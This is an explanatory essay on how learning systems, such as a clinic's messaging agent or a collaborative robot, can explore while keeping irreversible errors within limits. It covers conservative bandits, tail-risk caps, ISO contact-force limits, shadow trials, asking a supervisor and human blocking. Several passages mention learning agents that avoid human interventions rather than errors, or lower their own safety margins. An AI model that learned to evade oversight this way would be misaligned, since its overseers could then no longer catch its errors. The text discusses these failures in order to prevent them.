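Once there is a baseline, the operator can require the learner to stay near it. The mathematics comes from *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result of only the one it picked. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their rule is

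Σ Xₛ(chosen) ≥ (1 − α) × Σ Xₛ(default), summed over s = 1, …, t, for every round t

where Xₛ is the reward in round s, the default is the option the company already uses, and α is the share of its performance that the company will risk, here 0.1. Because the rule applies in every round, the learner can't run up a large loss in spring and make it good by winter. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget.

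In their simulations the default earns 0.5 on average, so with α = 0.1 the learner must average at least 0.45. Each use of the default adds 0.05 to the learner's surplus over that minimum. An untested option might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45 of the surplus, so the learner has to choose the default nine times before it can try one.

| Rounds | Choice | Reward the learner can count on so far | Reward required so far | Budget |
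|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Default | 4.50 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | Trial | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 11–19 | Default | 9.00 | 8.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | Trial | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

Trials can become more frequent as evidence comes in. Once there is strong evidence that the new option earns at least 0.3, a trial risks only 0.15, which three default rounds are enough to cover. Earlier trials also count for more, because they can now be credited with earning something. Once the minimum supported by the evidence exceeds 0.45, trials need no budget.

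Wu and colleagues' algorithm keeps to the rule with a probability that the operator chooses, such as 99%. Its caution adds regret in proportion to 1/α, so halving α, the permitted loss, roughly doubles the extra regret. They proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Building up the whole budget before exploring is much worse, because it multiplies the regret, whereas their method only adds to it.

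The clinic's 5% exploration rate is well within a 10% allowance. Even if every trial failed, the agent would keep 95% of its baseline performance, provided it built up some budget first and spread the trials out.

Later work varies the rule. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), every round has to reach the required fraction in expectation, so good rounds cannot make up for a bad one. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with learners whose actions change the situation they face next, and points out that such a learner may end up in a situation the baseline would never have reached. Returning to the old booking method, for instance, does not help much if the agent has already filled the next two weeks with the wrong appointments.

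The rule is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm if everything goes into one score. Suppose a successful message counts as 1 and a missed emergency as −1,000. With a default that succeeds 80% of the time and α = 0.1, each ordinary message adds 0.08 to the budget. The agent could then miss an emergency every 12,500 messages, or about four times a year, and still satisfy the rule. The clinic therefore has to score harm separately from bookings.

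### Why a cap on average harm permits disasters

Much research on safe learning does keep a separate account. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the learner maximises its expected reward while its expected cost stays under a cap d:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R and C are the total reward and total cost of one episode, such as a day's work. Good bookings can no longer offset missed emergencies, but because the cap applies to average cost, harmless days can still offset terrible ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest. Its average cost is 10, well under their example cap of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the cap. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same objection and replaces the plain average with a function that can concentrate on the worst outcomes.

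Tetteh and Fleming also measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 in their example. They tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with hazards to avoid, and the average cost of the worst 10% was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cap. In eight of the nine reported results, the average over all episodes was also above the cap, so checking the overall average would have revealed the problem too. Only the ninth result was for a system that was safe on average. Its mean cost was 19, under the cap of 25, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9, while the best algorithms had returns over 25.

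On the navigation task that Tetteh and Fleming studied most closely, the learner's return fell towards zero with stricter penalties, and its worst episodes still stayed at more than five times the cap. On simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth of episodes under the cap without ruining performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when the learner can often produce episodes that are both safe and productive. An operator should probably check for such episodes before tightening a limit, because without them the agent may learn to stop working.

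For very rare harm, even averaging over the worst tenth of messages is too broad. Suppose a missed emergency counts as 1,000 units of harm and happens once in 10,000 messages, and no other message causes harm. The average harm is 0.1 units per message. The average over the worst tenth is still only 1 unit, because 999 of the 1,000 messages in that tenth are harmless. For errors like this, the clinic should cap the probability of the error.

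### Limits on contact between robots and people

Industrial robotics caps the harm in each single event. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It gives a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. ISO (2025) has since moved most of its requirements into a revised standard, ISO 10218-2. The contact limits went into Annex M unchanged, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the forces, some of which are:

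| Body region | Maximum force (newtons) | About the weight of |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 7 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 | 11 kg |
| Chest | 140 | 14 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 14 kg |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 22 kg |

These limits apply to lasting contact, as when an arm presses a hand against a table. For contacts under half a second, the limits are at least twice as high, so a hand may take 280 newtons. However, the specification did not allow impacts to the head or neck, according to slides by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute.

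These limits are based on pain. *Pain threshold map*, published by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, describes the main study. Researchers at the University of Mainz held about 100 volunteers still and pressed a blunt plunger, 14 millimetres square, against 29 points on the body. They increased the force by 2 to 5 newtons a second until the pressure began to hurt and the volunteer pushed a button. This produced about 9,000 usable measurements. Other values came from earlier German recommendations, and Fraunhofer IFF marks some of the limits as literature values that no volunteer study had verified. The Mainz study tested only slowly increasing pressure, so the higher limits for brief impacts are based on separate evidence.

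An engineer then converts force into a speed limit for the robot. The specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For a hand, k is 75 newtons per millimetre and m_H is 0.6 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg and the contact is brief, the robot may move at up to about 1.4 metres a second. If the hand is trapped and cannot recoil, m_H is in effect infinite, and the same force limit allows only about 0.3 metres a second. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's formula does not explicitly cover the trapped hand.

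It is also not always clear which limit applies. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the definitions in ISO/TS 15066 conflict when a robot briefly traps a hand and then backs away. An assessor could classify the contact as lasting because the hand could not move, with a limit of 140 newtons, or as brief because it ended quickly, with a limit of 280 newtons. A clinic's error budget can have the same problem, so the clinic should decide beforehand whether an emergency counts as missed if the agent overlooks it but a nurse catches it four minutes later.

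One advantage of the robot limits is that a learning robot can try many ways of moving, as long as a separate controller that its learning cannot alter keeps it below the speed at which a collision would hurt. Because the limits are set at the onset of pain, people should recover from the contacts they permit, and the operator can treat those contacts as reversible errors.

The present limits govern how hard a robot may touch someone but not how often, and a worker whom a robot bumps painlessly every five minutes would still have grounds for complaint. A draft ISO report, *Safety of machinery*, classifies contacts by frequency as well as type. The present limits are also guidance, not a requirement, since Annex M is informative. They would need fresh justification in a hospital, because ISO wrote the standard for working adults in places where the public has little or no access. *Evolution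 of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists medical robots and service robots for the public among the exclusions from its companion standard for robot makers.

### When a thousand copies learn the same thing

The arithmetic of repeated risk assumed that errors are independent, but copies of one system may make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the agent, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance per year of learning a dangerous rule, such as that tightness in the chest means asthma. If the agents learn separately, about one clinic a year will be affected, and there is almost no chance that ten will be. If they all share one memory or one set of weights, and the shared system has the same one in 1,000 chance, nothing happens in most years, but in a bad year the agents at all 1,000 clinics learn the rule. The expected number of affected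 clinics per year is the same in both cases.

The chance that no clinic is affected is actually much better with sharing, at 99.9% compared with 37%. So that number cannot be the only test. The developer also needs a limit on how many people one wrong lesson may reach before somebody stops it, which is roughly

people reached = clinics × messages a day × share of messages the lesson spoils × days until someone stops it

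If the lesson causes an error in one message in 10,000, a single clinic will see a case about every 50 days, while a thousand clinics will together see 20 on the first day. Twenty similar cases in a day are much easier to recognise as a pattern than two cases seven weeks apart, as long as someone is comparing them across clinics. The correction can also reach every clinic at once, but the error will already have affected 20 patients.

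Releasing a lesson to a few clinics first reduces the number. Google reports that changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of its outages, so it recommends gradual releases. But the trial has to last long enough to catch the fault. Ten clinics together handle 2,000 messages a day, so a one-day trial would miss this fault about four times in five.

An error rate that is low for one clinic can still produce many errors across all of them. At one irreversible error per million messages, each clinic has a 95% chance of a year without one. The developer, whose agents handle 50 million messages, should expect 50. To have a 95% chance of none at any clinic, it would need a rate near one in a billion. That is probably unachievable for a system in such wide use, so the developer has to set a limit for all its clinics together and show that the total is lower than the baseline's.

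### Whether a budget treats injuries as something to spend

Google writes of spending the error budget and says that an outage is no longer a "bad" thing. A clinic that talked about its patients this way would deserve criticism. Harm from wrong advice should not be treated as a routine part of running a service, and the person harmed may gain nothing from what the agent learned. Google names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to its view that perfect reliability is the wrong target.

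Errors happen whether or not anyone sets a limit. The current nurses also miss emergencies, though nobody planned for that. Without a limit, whoever is in charge that week decides whether to stop the agent, and that person may have promised savings or have no nurses to spare. An official target of zero gives staff a reason to hide the first error. Setting a higher limit doesn't permit errors up to that number, just as a hospital can decide in advance how many infections will close a ward without permitting staff to infect patients.

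The objection is right that a manager with three permitted errors left in December may act as if they would do no harm. The clinic can guard against this by letting unused allowances expire, investigating every injury even when the total is within the limit, and allowing only experiments whose errors can be reversed. The agent may then run a trial that is expected to cause two extra booking failures a day, but it may not run one on the grounds that the limit leaves room for a missed emergency.

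Under this rule, the clinic still foresees some irreversible harm, and a patient harmed by an error is no better off because the clinic foresaw the error but did not plan it. The rule matters more for future patients, because a clinic that is not allowed to use up its remaining errors has a reason to keep reducing errors after it has met the limit.

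## Learning methods that keep errors within the limits

Several methods help keep a system's errors within the limits, but they differ in how much they expose other people to those errors while the system learns. A developer should start with the methods that expose nobody and use the others only for what the system cannot learn from the first group.

### Learning without exposing anyone

In a simulator, the clinic agent can make any mistake without hurting anyone. A second language model can play the patients, including some who mention chest pain in the third line of a message about something else. The developer can create more of these messages in an afternoon than the clinic receives in a year. But the simulated patients behave the way the developer and the model expect patients to. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh et al., 2026) measures the gap between a simulator and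 reality by how differently the two respond to the same action. The gap tends to be widest where developers have the least data, which is also where the agent has the most to learn.

Past records come from real patients, but they cannot show the results of anything the staff never tried. Methods that train on past records usually penalise actions the records do not cover, because the agent might otherwise choose a harmful action that looks good. This makes the agent safer at the start but, as Roknilamouki and colleagues point out, the same caution later keeps it from trying anything new.

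In *shadow running*, the system decides on live cases, but a person acts without seeing its decisions. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for such trials in pathology, calls this a silent trial. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. The system is frozen during a silent trial so that the results describe a single version. A learning agent can also practice this way by comparing its hidden decisions with the person's each evening and updating itself. The new version can then be frozen and put through a silent trial.

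Shadow running uncovers practical faults that tests on old data miss. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), it can test how quickly the system responds, how often data are missing and how many patients the system covers. It does not find every fault. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a primary-care provider in Kenya. Testing before deployment did not show that slow computer systems were delaying the tool's feedback. Observers found the delay only when they followed clinicians using the live tool. Penda also ran the tool in shadow mode for clinicians in the comparison group and recorded the alerts they would have received.

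The main limitation of shadow running is that it cannot show what happens when the system acts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports on a model that listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year, while the existing process still decided who received help with rent. Over the year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. That was good evidence about the model's predictions, although 12 of the 100 received rent assistance anyway, and some of them may have kept their homes because of it. The trial could not show whether helping the others would have kept them housed, so the researchers planned a randomised trial. Similarly, the clinic's system cannot learn how people reply to its question about days while its decisions to ask are hidden, because nobody receives the question.

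*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running first for high-risk uses, and a limited release with stopping criteria set in advance where the system's output directly influences what people do. An operator can also return a system to shadow running if it goes wrong. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a medical imaging platform where a model must pass silent validation before clinicians see its output. After a later breach, the model goes back for silent revalidation, and if that does not resolve the problem, the platform returns to an earlier version.

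### Asking a supervisor

However long the agent practises, it will eventually receive a message unlike any it has seen. It can then ask a nurse. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when asking is enough to prevent irreversible errors, which the paper calls catastrophes.

In their model, the agent sees a case in each round and either acts or asks the supervisor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of getting through round t without an irreversible error, given that none has happened before. The agent's aim is to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T rounds:

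P(no irreversible error) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Most learning theory adds payoffs across rounds, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. When payoffs are multiplied instead, a single payoff of zero makes the whole result zero, however well the other rounds go. Regret is the agent's shortfall against a reference policy, in this case the supervisor's, so it equals the product of the supervisor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's.

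Suppose the nurse would cause an irreversible error on one message in a million, and the agent on one in 10,000. The earlier table puts their chances of getting through a year without one at 95% and 0.7%, so the regret is about 0.94 out of a possible 1. Yet the average difference per message is about 0.0001, which would count as nearly perfect in most learning theory. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also require the share of cases on which the agent asks to approach zero, because an agent that asks too often saves the nurse little work.

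The agent never sees its payoffs and learns only from the supervisor's answers. After an uneventful message, it cannot tell whether it ran a risk of one in a million or one in ten.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that the two requirements are incompatible in general. Any agent whose questions become rare is nearly certain to cause an irreversible error in some settings where the supervisor would certainly cause none. In an invented example, a million messages fall evenly into 10,000 kinds. For each kind, one of two replies is completely safe, and the other carries a one in 40,000 risk of an irreversible error. Which reply is safe varies from kind to kind without any pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe reply for at most 1,000 kinds. It has to guess for the other 9,000, and about half its guesses are wrong, so it sends about 450,000 risky replies. These should cause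 about 11 irreversible errors, and the chance that they cause none is about one in 77,000.

Asking about every kind once would solve this example. But in the proof, the number of kinds grows with the number of messages, and always faster than the number of questions.

The positive result needs an assumption called *local generalisation*, which means that the supervisor's answer to one case is nearly as safe in a similar case:

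|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here π(x) is what the supervisor would do in case x, and L limits how quickly an answer can become less safe as the cases become less alike. If the nurse moved the booking when a patient wrote "Can I come on Friday instead?", doing the same for "Would Friday be possible?" should add almost no risk. Without an assumption like this, the system could learn nothing about one message from the nurse's answer to another.

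The agent needs more than local generalisation, because the settings in the negative proof satisfy that assumption too. The supervisor's policy must also belong to a known class of rules that a learner could master if every mistake were reversible. A class meets this condition if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the cases could force on the best possible learner. It also meets the condition if it has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way, and the cases are not concentrated on a few points. The 10,000 unrelated kinds of message do not meet the condition, because no simple rule describes them. When both assumptions hold, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm brings the regret and the rate of asking towards zero.

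### The algorithm on five messages

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the algorithm in which the agent keeps a set of weighted candidate rules. The weights determine how likely it is to propose each action. After proposing one, the agent looks for the most similar stored case in which the supervisor chose that action. If the case is similar enough, the agent carries out its proposal. Otherwise, it asks for help, does what the supervisor would do, and stores the new case. It also asks about a small random share of cases and lowers the weight of every rule that gave the wrong answer.

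Suppose the clinic agent has to mark each message as routine or urgent and starts with three rules of equal weight (a real agent would need far more). One marks chest pain as urgent, one marks any symptom as urgent, and one marks everything as routine. The distance between messages ranges from 0, for identical messages, to 1, and the agent asks when the distance is above 0.2.

| Message | Proposal | Distance to nearest stored case with that answer | What happens |
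|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" | Routine | No stored case | The agent asks, the nurse answers "routine", and the agent stores the message |
| "Could I come on Friday instead?" | Routine | 0.1 | The agent marks it as routine |
| "I need more tablets. My chest has hurt since breakfast." | Routine, by bad luck | 0.7 | The agent asks, the nurse answers "urgent", and the agent stores the message |
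| "My chest has been hurting since I got up." | Urgent | No more than 0.1 | The agent marks it as urgent |
| "Can I move Tuesday's visit? I still have a cold." | Routine | 0.15 | The agent marks it as routine, and a random check confirms the answer |

The random check reduces the weight of the any-symptom rule from 33% to 16%, because that rule would have marked the cold as urgent. The rule that marks everything as routine now has 42%, although the nurse contradicted it on the message about tablets. This is because only random checks change the weights, and that message wasn't randomly checked. So the agent may well propose "routine" for the next report of chest pain. It would still ask the nurse, because the stored messages that the nurse called routine are all about moving appointments.

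The safety of the method comes from combining the two parts. The weighted rules limit how often the agent disagrees with the nurse, and the distance check limits how much risk each disagreement can add:

total added risk ≤ L × distance threshold × number of disagreements

The weak point is how the agent measures the distance between messages. "Could I come on Friday instead? I have some chest pain" shares most of its words with a message the nurse called routine. If the agent measures the distance as 0.15, it may mark the message as routine without asking. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with spots on X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot over 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as alike, whereas a good measure would place them far apart. The guarantee therefore depends on a measure that already separates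 dangerous cases from safe ones. They acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect detection of unfamiliar cases, which remains an open problem. Before relying on such an agent, a clinic should test it on pairs of messages that differ by one alarming phrase.

The guarantee also takes effect slowly. If describing a case takes n numbers, the 2025 bound on the rate of asking falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 1, the agent needs 16 times as many cases to halve the guaranteed rate. With n = 10, it needs about four million times as many, and a patient's message probably takes more than ten numbers to describe. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent may do better, and starting with old messages that nurses have already sorted would help. But Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

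Their 2025 paper also covers agents whose actions change the situations they face later. In what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that can only experiment cannot tell which is which. Many earlier guarantees avoided this problem by measuring only how well the agent acted in the situations it got itself into. By that standard, a clinic agent that has filled the next two weeks with the wrong appointments is doing well if it then manages the diary sensibly. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a nurse who started with the same diary and kept it in order.

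The proof shows that an agent that avoids irreversible errors nearly as well as its supervisor will earn nearly as much reward. Over T rounds, its total reward falls short of the supervisor's by at most T + 1 times its total added risk of such errors. If that risk approaches zero, so does the average shortfall per round. The proof again assumes that the agent can transfer answers between similar situations.

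All these guarantees compare the agent with its supervisor, so a nurse who misses emergencies will train an agent that misses them too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such a system unless some supervisor is almost always safe. They also assume that the supervisor follows one fixed policy and answers before anything happens. Two nurses who disagree would violate this assumption, as would a tired nurse who approves requests without reading them (supervisors' attention is covered below).

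### Blocking dangerous actions

An agent that asks for help has to recognise when it needs it. An older method leaves this to a person who watches and steps in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a human spend four hours watching an agent learn to play Atari video games and blocking any action that would lead to a catastrophe. They then trained a second model to imitate the human's decisions and take over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. An agent without this blocking failed to avoid them because it forgot what it had learned earlier. In more complex settings, the method would have needed more human labour than was feasible.

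Robotics researchers have since reduced the work and made more use of each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases that decision on how novel and risky the situation is. HIL-SERL stores the human's corrections so that the robot can keep learning from them. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, so it does not require the human's correction to be the best possible action. *UniIntervene++* trains an intervention agent to decide when to step in, what to do, and when to hand back control. A human can still take over if the agent fails.

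Penalising interventions suits a clinic in one respect, because a nurse can often tell a reply is wrong without knowing the best one. But it teaches the agent to avoid interventions, which is not quite the same as avoiding errors. If nurses step in quickly over rude replies but seldom notice wrong doses, the agent will learn more about being polite than about getting doses right.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

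At two in the morning there may be no nurse to ask or to intervene, but the agent can still abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent whose only choice is whether to abstain or follow a policy it already has. It earns 0 if it abstains and at most 1 if it acts, but by acting it can lose any amount.

They assume that the policy works on the most familiar kind of case and that similar cases have similar rewards. The algorithm draws a *trusted region* around the familiar cases and divides it into small boxes. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it acts and records the average reward in each box, until the evidence shows that acting there does harm:

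average reward + margin for chance + margin for differences within the box < 0

Suppose the agent has answered 30 overnight messages in one box, with an average reward of −0.5. Adding margins of 0.3 and 0.1 gives a favourable estimate that is still negative, at −0.1, so the agent stops answering such messages. Until then, it harms patients to find out that it should stop. Liaw and Plaut accept this because they choose the region so that mistakes inside it are bad but not catastrophic.

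They also prove that some caution is necessary. If an agent always acts on its first case, whatever that case is, its expected regret can be infinite. This happens when very unfamiliar cases are common enough and the loss grows with unfamiliarity. Ordinary learning methods that begin by trying every option once act on the first case in this way.

No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero if every case is very unfamiliar. Two worlds may look identical until the agent acts, even though acting earns 1 every time in one and a single action is ruinous in the other. An agent that acts risks ruin, and one that never acts may give up a reward in every round. Abstaining doesn't show what acting would have done, so the agent can't safely find out which world it is in until somebody supplies information from outside.

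For any fixed distribution of cases, the algorithm's average regret approaches zero, though slowly if cases vary in many ways or unfamiliar ones are common. The more serious problem for a clinic is the assumption that similar cases have similar rewards. Over 50,000 cases, the trusted region has a radius of about 11. If the reward can fall by at most 1 for each unit of distance, no mistake inside the region can reduce it by much more than 11. If missing an emergency reduces the reward by 1,000, then under this assumption every emergency must be at a distance of at least 1,000, far outside the region. But patients mention emergencies in ordinary messages about prescriptions, and those messages may be well inside the region.

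Abstaining must also be safe. The agent can leave a request for a new appointment until morning without harm, but a patient who reports chest pain could die waiting for a reply. Overnight, the agent should therefore default to telling patients how to get urgent help, and a person should be on call for anything that might be an emergency. The algorithm also never reopens a box it has closed, so if the clinic later fixes the cause of the bad replies, someone has to reset the agent's record.

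### Widening a known safe region

The trusted region above has a fixed size, but other methods start from a small set of behaviours known to be safe and enlarge it as evidence comes in. Engineers have tested some of these methods on real machines.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, a system that starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or past data and keeps it as a fallback. SOOPER learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and estimates how uncertain that model is. Before each exploratory action, it adds the cost so far in the current run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then returns to the fallback. It takes the action only if the total is below the limit.

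For example, suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 5. The model predicts a further cost of 3.5, and uncertainty adds 2. The total is 10.5, so the system uses the fallback. After more runs, uncertainty adds only 1, so the total is 9.5 and the system may try the action. Meanwhile, it practises in its learned model, where each run ends when the fallback would have taken over. It therefore learns to look for better routes that do not trigger the fallback.

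Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. In each of five separate training runs, the car started with a policy from a simulator and then learned on the real track. It ended with roughly twice the reward of the starting policy and kept to the safety limit throughout. SOOPER also stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks where the physics differed from what the starting policy had learned.

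This is good evidence that a machine can learn on real hardware without crashing first. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe and that the model's uncertainty is realistic. It also limits only the expected harm in each run, so a rare disaster can fit within the limit, as with the average caps discussed earlier. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of particular dangerous states to future work. The car was also reset after each run, which isn't possible with patients.

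*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns without resetting the machine. The method accepts a plan only if it stays within the limits under every model that fits the data and ends in a region already known to be safe. Among these plans, it picks one that would reach an informative situation under at least one of the models. The machine either reaches that situation and learns from it, or ends up somewhere else and learns that the model was wrong. Prajapat and colleagues prove that with high probability the machine stays safe throughout and learns enough in a finite time to perform close to the best safe policy it can reach. But the method can never discover a safe behaviour if every way of getting there passes through behaviour that it cannot show to be safe.

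Chance disturbances, such as a wheel slipping or an object moving unpredictably after a push, make the boundary harder to find. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model that predicts how dangerous each position is and how uncertain that prediction is. In the strictest version of the method, a new position counts as safe only if its danger is below the limit and the robot can reach it safely despite random movement and then get back.

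In 80 simulated trials in which a robot moved as intended only 35% of the time, this version reached the goal every time and never broke the safety limit. An earlier method that ignored this randomness broke the limit in 65% of trials. Shinde and colleagues also had a simulated arm push its way past objects of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. With one setting for the assumed amount of random movement, the arm reached the goal in 82% of 55 trials and broke the limit in 3.6%. With another, it reached the goal in 76% and never broke the limit, though the true rate of violations could still be a few per cent, given only 55 trials. They also tested a real arm holding a spatula on a table of Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and foam. It got past the cans in both an easy and a hard layout without tipping any beyond the limit, while an arm that headed straight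 for the goal knocked cans over.

The version for pushing objects no longer guarantees that the robot can get back, and it ignores what happens when one object hits another. When it finds no safe way forward, it gradually lowers its safety margin to a set minimum. In separate simulated driving trials, lowering the margin raised the success rate from 70% to 88% and the rate of violations from 6.8% to 9.9%. Near people, an operator should not let a robot lower its safety margin by itself, since a stuck robot can stop and call someone instead.

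These methods work best when there is a measurable warning before harm occurs. A can tilts before it falls, so the robot can stop at a tilt it knows to be harmless. A hospital robot that measures how hard it is pressing against something could get a similar warning. The clinic agent gets no such warning before it misses a heart attack, because marking 500 messages correctly does not show how close it came to being wrong. The clinic can still expand the agent's tasks gradually, letting it change existing bookings before it makes new ones, with a nurse as the fallback. But the clinic would have to judge for itself which tasks are similar, without the mathematical guarantee.

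### Exploring with a policy that stays fixed

The methods for widening a safe region update the agent while it works, so nobody can test beforehand exactly how it will behave next week. Roknilamouki and colleagues separate exploring from updating. They train a policy in a simulator both to do its job and to collect useful data, then freeze it. The developer can test that exact policy before release and later use the data it collects to train the next version.

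The policy should gather data near the edge of what it knows, since it learns little from familiar cases and cannot safely go far beyond them. Roknilamouki and colleagues give each situation an uncertainty score U and choose a target level, below the point at which harm becomes irreversible. During training, they add this reward to the ordinary one for each step Δ:

extra reward = α⟨∇U, Δ⟩ + β⟨W∇U, Δ⟩

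The angle brackets measure how far the step goes in a given direction. ∇U is the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest. The weight α is positive when uncertainty is below the target level and negative when it is above, so the first term moves the policy toward the edge from either side. W rotates the direction by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards movement along the edge. β is largest at the target level.

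The second term prevents a failure that they call parking. A policy that gets extra reward just for being at the edge can go to one spot and keep collecting the same data there. In their simulation of a robot moving on a plane, such a policy stayed in a small area, while the policy with both terms circled the uncertain region and then went on to its goal.

There is much less evidence for this method than for the race car method. Roknilamouki and colleagues tested it only in that two-dimensional simulation, using an uncertainty score they wrote by hand. A real developer would have to estimate that score. With more than two dimensions, there is no single direction along the edge, so the policy may circle one path and miss the rest of the edge.

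The approach still fits the clinic's trial of asking patients which days suit them. The developer could fix in advance which messages the agent may experiment on, including some that differ slightly from familiar ones, such as requests to book for a whole family. To avoid parking, the clinic could set a quota for each kind of message. Because the agent does not change during the trial, it will keep repeating a bad experiment, so something outside the agent has to stop the trial when the error budget runs out.

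### Matching methods to errors

A developer can combine these methods. The clinic agent might practise on old messages, run in shadow mode, ask a nurse about unfamiliar symptoms, and experiment only with bookings. None of these methods makes it acceptable to experiment live with errors the clinic never allows, such as signing as a nurse or altering a log. The developer should test for those errors in simulation and block them in the live system with technical barriers that the agent's learning cannot change.

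| Method | Errors it suits | Use in a clinic or hospital | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and past records | All classes, including those never allowed live | Practising on hidden reports of chest pain | Real patients behave differently, or the records lack the action |
| Shadow running | Errors allowed only under supervision, while a nurse makes the decisions | Comparing the agent's urgent messages with the nurse's | It cannot show the effects of acting |
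| Asking a supervisor | Errors allowed only under supervision, including irreversible ones | Sorting messages with unfamiliar symptoms | A dangerous case looks familiar, or the supervisor is wrong |
| Human blocking | Errors allowed only under supervision that a person can recognise in time | Stopping a wrong reply before it goes out | Watching everything takes too much labour |
| Abstention without a supervisor | Errors that waiting would prevent | Leaving a booking request until morning | Waiting does harm, or danger lies close to familiar cases |
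| Widening a safe region | Physical errors that give a measurable warning | Teaching a hospital robot to move objects | The fallback is unsafe, or danger comes without warning |
| Fixed exploring policy | Allowed errors, which are easy to reverse | Asking patients which days suit them | It repeats a bad trial until someone stops it |

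## How medicine lets beginners practise on patients

Every surgeon has to operate on a living person for the first time, and that patient could often have had a surgeon who had done the operation hundreds of times. Teaching hospitals have dealt with this for more than a century through residency, the supervised training that Bosk observed in Chicago.

### Residents and attendings

After medical school, US doctors spend roughly three to seven years as residents, depending on the specialty. They examine patients, order tests, prescribe drugs and, in surgery, operate. Doctors who have finished this training are called attendings. Senior residents supervise junior ones, so a patient who becomes breathless at night may first see a first-year resident, who can ask a senior resident for help. The senior resident can phone the attending at home.

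The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits US residency programmes. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) make the attending physician ultimately responsible for the patient and define three levels of supervision. In *direct supervision*, the attending is in the room for the key parts of the patient's care or follows the care live over a video link. In *indirect supervision*, the attending isn't watching but can give advice immediately and step in if necessary. In *oversight*, the attending reviews the work afterwards.

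First-year residents must start under direct supervision. The programme's director and teaching staff then decide how much authority each resident gets, and the right amount depends on the patient as well as the resident. A resident who treats ordinary pneumonia with the attending down the corridor may need the attending at the bedside when a patient with pneumonia deteriorates. Each programme must also specify when residents have to contact their supervisor, and residents must know the limits of their authority.

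ACGME proposed a revision of these rules in September 2026, to take effect in July 2028. The revision would keep the three levels and require every programme to define how it assesses whether a resident is ready for more independence.

### One operation, from watching to teaching

A level of supervision only makes sense for a specific task. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed dividing a doctor's work into *entrustable professional activities*, which are units of work that a hospital can hand over to a trainee who has shown the competence to do them unsupervised. *Entrustment* is the decision to let a learner do one defined task with a stated amount of supervision.

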